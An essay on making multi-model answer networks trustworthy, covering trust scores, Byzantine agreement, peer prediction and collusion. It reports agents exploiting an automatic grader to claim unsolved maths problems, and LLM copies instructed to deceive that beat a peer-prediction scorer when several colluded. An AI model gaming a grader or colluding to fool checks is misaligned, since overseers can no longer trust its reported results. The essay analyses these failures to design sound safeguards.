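An operator can also earn trust honestly for months and then cheat on one valuable lease. If a node has been right on 450 of 500 controls, one more wrong answer lowers its score by less than 0.2 percentage points. Capping each node's weight limits the damage but sacrifices some accuracy while the node is honest. The organiser can check valuable leases more often, since an operator gains most by cheating on those.

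It is sensible for trust to fall faster than it rises, but this shouldn't distort the accuracy estimate. If every wrong answer counted three times, an honest node that was right 80% of the time would score 57%, and its weight on two-answer questions would fall from 1.39 to 0.29. It seems better to adjust the cap instead. After a serious and suspicious error, the organiser can halve the node's maximum weight at once and restore it gradually over the next 100 controls.

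### When agreement sets the score

Suppose only A, D, E and F answer a run of two-option leases. D, E and F always agree, and their combined weight of 2.54 exceeds A's 2.20, so they outvote A whenever it disagrees with them. A disagrees on 34% of leases and is right on about four in five of those.

If the organiser updates each score by agreement with the winning answer, A's score falls every time the copies outvote its correct answer. A started with 45 right answers out of 50 and D with 35. After about 30 more leases, both score 81%, and D is ahead after that.

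The same thing can happen when all seven nodes vote. Suppose the organiser starts with the control results and, after each long batch of leases, replaces every node's score with the share of verdicts it agreed with. My calculation gives these results:

| Batch | A's score | Score of D, E and F | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| 2 | 89% | 77% | 82% |
| 3 | 80% | 86% | 70% |
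| 4 | 66% | 100% | 70% |

In the first batch, A and B together can outvote the copies. But the copies' votes help decide the verdicts, so the copies agree with the verdicts more often than they are right. Their weight therefore rises, and in the second batch they lose only when A, B and C all oppose them. By the third batch they decide every verdict. This happens without any cheating, and the copies would seem to be steadily improving to an organiser who looked only at agreement.

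Control tasks prevent this because their answers don't depend on the vote. On controls, A is still right 90% of the time and D 70%, however many verdicts D has won. The organiser should therefore update trust scores only from controls and from live work that a lawyer has marked. Fortytwo's reputation system has no such independent check after its entry tests.

### What Byzantine agreement guarantees

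In a network with no organiser, the nodes have to agree on a verdict themselves. Some of them may be Byzantine, meaning they can behave in any way, including telling different nodes different things. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who have to agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Classical agreement protocols work only if fewer than one third of the nodes are faulty, so seven nodes can tolerate two faulty ones.

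Suppose a verdict needs approval from five of the seven nodes, and at most two nodes are faulty. If two conflicting verdicts both got five approvals, at least three nodes must have approved both. At least one of those three would be honest, and honest nodes follow the rule against approving conflicting verdicts, so both verdicts can't pass. With three faulty nodes this argument fails, because they could be the only nodes that approved both. The lease network would exceed the limit of two if the operator of D, E and F turned dishonest.

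The protocol guarantees that all honest nodes reach the same decision, but that decision can still be wrong. If all seven nodes are honest but misread a break clause, the protocol will work correctly but still return the wrong answer. The lease organiser counts the votes itself, so it doesn't need such a protocol.

### Two weighted systems for language models

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports accurate results with six of seven nodes faulty (85.7%). The "faulty" nodes ran a somewhat weaker model than the honest node, such as Llama 3 8B instead of Llama 3.1 8B. They weren't trying to deceive anyone, so the result doesn't show a way past the classical limit. The researchers also picked ten questions per task that strong models tended to get right and weak ones wrong.

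In this system, each node has a confidence score. A node first adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The network then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence among the nodes that hold it, and uses the number of nodes only to break ties. In one example, six nodes answered 18 with a confidence of 0.005, and one node answered 6 with a confidence of 0.656. The network chose 6, which was correct.

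The extra information comes from a probe that reads a model's internal activity and predicts whether its answer is right. The researchers trained the probes on answers already marked right or wrong. They also tried simply asking models how confident they were, using GPT-4o-mini as the honest node and GPT-3.5-turbo as the other six. These are the results when every node could communicate with every other:

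| Task | Source of confidence | Individual answers right at first | Final verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | Models' own statements | 70% | 90% |
| School maths | Probe | 14% | 100% |
| Safety judgments | Models' own statements | 26% | 30% |
| Safety judgments | Probe | 14% | 100% |

The probe results are impressive, since only the honest node was right at first. They show that a good error detector can find the one right answer among seven, but not that the system can withstand an attack. A dishonest node that could report a confidence of 1 for a lie would beat six honest nodes, because the number of nodes that agree hardly affects the result. Without access to the nodes' internals, the lease organiser would have to trust whatever confidence they reported. The models' own statements were also of little use on safety judgments, even without dishonesty.

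Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models Network*, stay within the classical limit. One node proposes its answer, and each of the others approves it unless it judges its own answer to be better. The proposal passes if nodes with more than two thirds of the total weight approve. A node's weight combines its share of the network's quality scores with its share of the trust scores:

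$$W=\alpha\times\text{quality share}+\beta\times\text{trust share},\qquad \alpha+\beta=1$$

The proofs assume that at most one third of the nodes are faulty, which effectively gives every node equal weight. When weights are unequal, the faulty nodes must instead hold at most one third of the total weight. In the lease network, A alone holds 34%, so it could break the guarantee by itself if it were dishonest, which is another reason to cap weights.

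For the extra information here, fifteen volunteers rated ten models to provide the initial quality scores, and the researchers drew the trust scores from assumed distributions. They measure security by how often a proposal gets enough approval, using a formula that treats votes as independent. This measure therefore doesn't test collusion, although the paper lists collusion among the threats.

In a separate test, four models proposed instructions for avoiding 20 traffic accidents and voted on one another's proposals. The volunteers gave the winning instructions an average of 92.25 out of 100, compared with 86–88 for each model alone. This suggests that models can pick good answers from one another's work when all of them are honest.

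### Paying nodes for informative reports

Peer prediction is designed to reward honest reports without an answer key, by giving a node credit when its report helps predict other nodes' reports. The simplest version awards 1 point whenever two nodes give the same answer, so nodes can score well by agreeing on a wrong answer.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that fits the boiler question. Suppose two nodes read each lease carefully. Both answer yes on 40% of leases, both answer no on 30%, and they disagree on the rest. Their average score for honest work is then 0.70 per lease. If both always answer yes without reading anything, their average score is 1.00.

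Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a remedy in 2013, which Shnayder and colleagues extend to more than two answers. It subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway:

$$\text{payment}=\mathbf 1[\text{same answer on a shared lease}]-\mathbf 1[\text{same answer on two different leases}]$$

Each term is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. The honest nodes each answer yes 55% of the time, so their answers about different leases match 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the time. An honest node scores 0.70 − 0.505 = 0.195 on average, while a node that always answers yes scores 1 − 1 = 0.

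Both nodes always answering yes is still an equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. If one node says yes to everything, the other earns nothing by reading the lease. Economists call this equilibrium uninformative because the reports reveal nothing about the leases. Under the simplest payment rule, it also tends to persist when participants adjust their strategies over time, according to *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025). Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, found that honesty typically isn't the best-paid equilibrium in the original peer-prediction method either, but that a slight modification can generally make it the best-paid one.

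Nodes can coordinate on false answers. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) shows that, for a large class of payment schemes, participants can't earn strictly more by answering honestly than by all agreeing to swap the labels, answering yes for no and no for yes.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, identify a more practical problem, which is that participants can coordinate on something easy to see that has nothing to do with the question. Suppose both nodes answer yes whenever a lease has an even number of pages, which is true of half of them. They always agree on shared leases and agree on different leases half the time, so they score 0.50, well above the 0.195 for honest work. Copies of one model don't need such a rule. If D and E each say yes 55% of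 the time and always agree on shared leases, they score 0.495 against each other whether they are right or wrong.

Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme based only on participants' reports can guarantee that honesty earns the most in such cases, unless its designer knows in advance how the reports are distributed. They propose checking some answers against a trusted marker and paying a fixed amount for the rest, which can make honesty the best strategy whatever the other participants do. They also show that this simple scheme needs fewer checks than the known methods that mix checks with peer prediction.

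For example, suppose careful reading costs an operator 10 cents per lease and raises its node's accuracy from 50% to 90%. If a right answer on a checked lease earns a $5 bonus, careful reading earns the operator an average of 0.4 × $5 = $2 more per checked lease. It pays as long as the organiser checks more than 5% of leases and the node can't predict which ones.

### Peer prediction with language models

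Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to long, free-form answers. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how probable one node's answer is before and after reading another's:

$$\text{score of A}=\ln P(\text{B's answer}\mid\text{A's answer})-\ln P(\text{B's answer})$$

If reading A's answer triples the probability the expert gives to B's answer, A scores ln 3, or 1.10. The expert doesn't have to know the right answer. Qiu and colleagues found that the expert can be far weaker than the models it scores, and that the method often resisted deception better when the gap in strength was large. The method still worked when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size. AI judges that rated answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size.

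But the theorems cover only participants who deceive alone. In one test, four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, some of them instructed to deceive, answered questions, and Mistral 7B served as the expert. A single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, they scored better. With a much smaller expert, honest copies still scored better when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

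How well the method works also depends heavily on the subject. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. I would want to see the method tested on leases before paying anyone this way.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used a related method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, to train a model not to give in to users. The model answered each true-or-false question several times and predicted how its other answers would be distributed. Training rewarded both accurate predictions and answers that were more common than predicted, and used no answers marked right or wrong. The share of answers that flipped under user pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

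The researchers compared four payment schemes, and only the two that pay more for rarer answers reduced flipping. They suggest that this premium causes the reduction, but call it a conjecture because they used only one dataset. All the answers also came from a single model, with no rival operators. The method rewards a model for reporting its existing beliefs, so it can't correct false ones.

### When nodes can communicate

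In a 2026 Google DeepMind experiment that Clark describes, 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 maths problems. They had a message board, private messages and a library that made every accepted solution visible to all. Their instructions forbade cheating. They solved 37 problems properly in about an hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the group had exploited it to get credit for the remaining 34.

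Only a small minority of the agents cheated. About 9% used the exploit readily, and another 5% hesitated before joining in. Another 24% refused and raised the alarm, while 62% never noticed. But each accepted solution removed a problem from the pool, so honest agents lost credit for work in progress. Some also saw false solutions accepted and concluded that the threat of punishment was a bluff. The whistleblowers couldn't remove false solutions, and nobody monitored the channel for reporting problems.

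This was one experiment with copies of one model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that misbehaviour might correlate dangerously across copies, though the copies in this experiment behaved quite differently from one another. Anderson also argues that agents that are safe individually often don't form a safe group.

For the lease network, the experiment shows that an anchor is only as reliable as the way it is marked. If a program gave three points to any summary that mentioned a contradiction, one operator could discover this and tell the rest. Every trust score would then rise together, and comparing nodes would not reveal the problem. A lawyer should therefore re-mark a sample of controls by hand. Operators also need a way to report faults to a person who can freeze the scores and cancel results.

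### Isolating the nodes and trusting the consistent group

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) instead proposes preventing nearly all communication between future AI systems far more capable than people. Each system would run in isolation and submit proofs that it is aligned, meaning roughly that it shares human values. The others would judge each proof without seeing one another's verdicts. The protocol would then find the "consistent group", the largest set of systems in which every pair agrees often enough, and treat its majority view as the truth. Systems would gain reputation by matching that view and could eventually earn release.

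The idea resembles a story about students who blame a missed exam on a flat tyre. The professor separates them and asks each of them which tyre it was. Students who are telling the truth will agree, while liars have to guess.

Negozio proves that the honest systems will form the consistent group, given enough judgments. Suppose there are seven systems and each honest one errs on 10% of judgments. Two honest systems then agree 82% of the time. With a suitable threshold, 200 judgments are enough to identify the honest group with at least 99.5% probability.

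The proof depends almost entirely on the assumption that any pair with a dishonest member agrees exactly half the time, and this assumption is easily violated. Two systems that approve every proof always agree, even without communicating, which is the uninformative equilibrium again. Two systems that always report the opposite of what they believe agree as often as two honest ones. Even honest systems can share errors, as current models do.

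In the lease network, A and B agree on 74% of two-option leases, and D, E and F agree on all of them. At any threshold above 54%, the copies would make up most or all of the largest consistent group, so their view would become the official truth. Nodes would then gain reputation by agreeing with that group, which would bring back the feedback problem.

Negozio acknowledges that the proposal doesn't explain how to build systems that differ enough from one another, or how to contain them. Hiding verdicts from peers is still a good idea, and the lease organiser can easily adopt it. But the protocol deliberately excludes human judgment and has no equivalent of a control task. It could add proofs with planted errors, since a group that approved them would be consistent but wrong.
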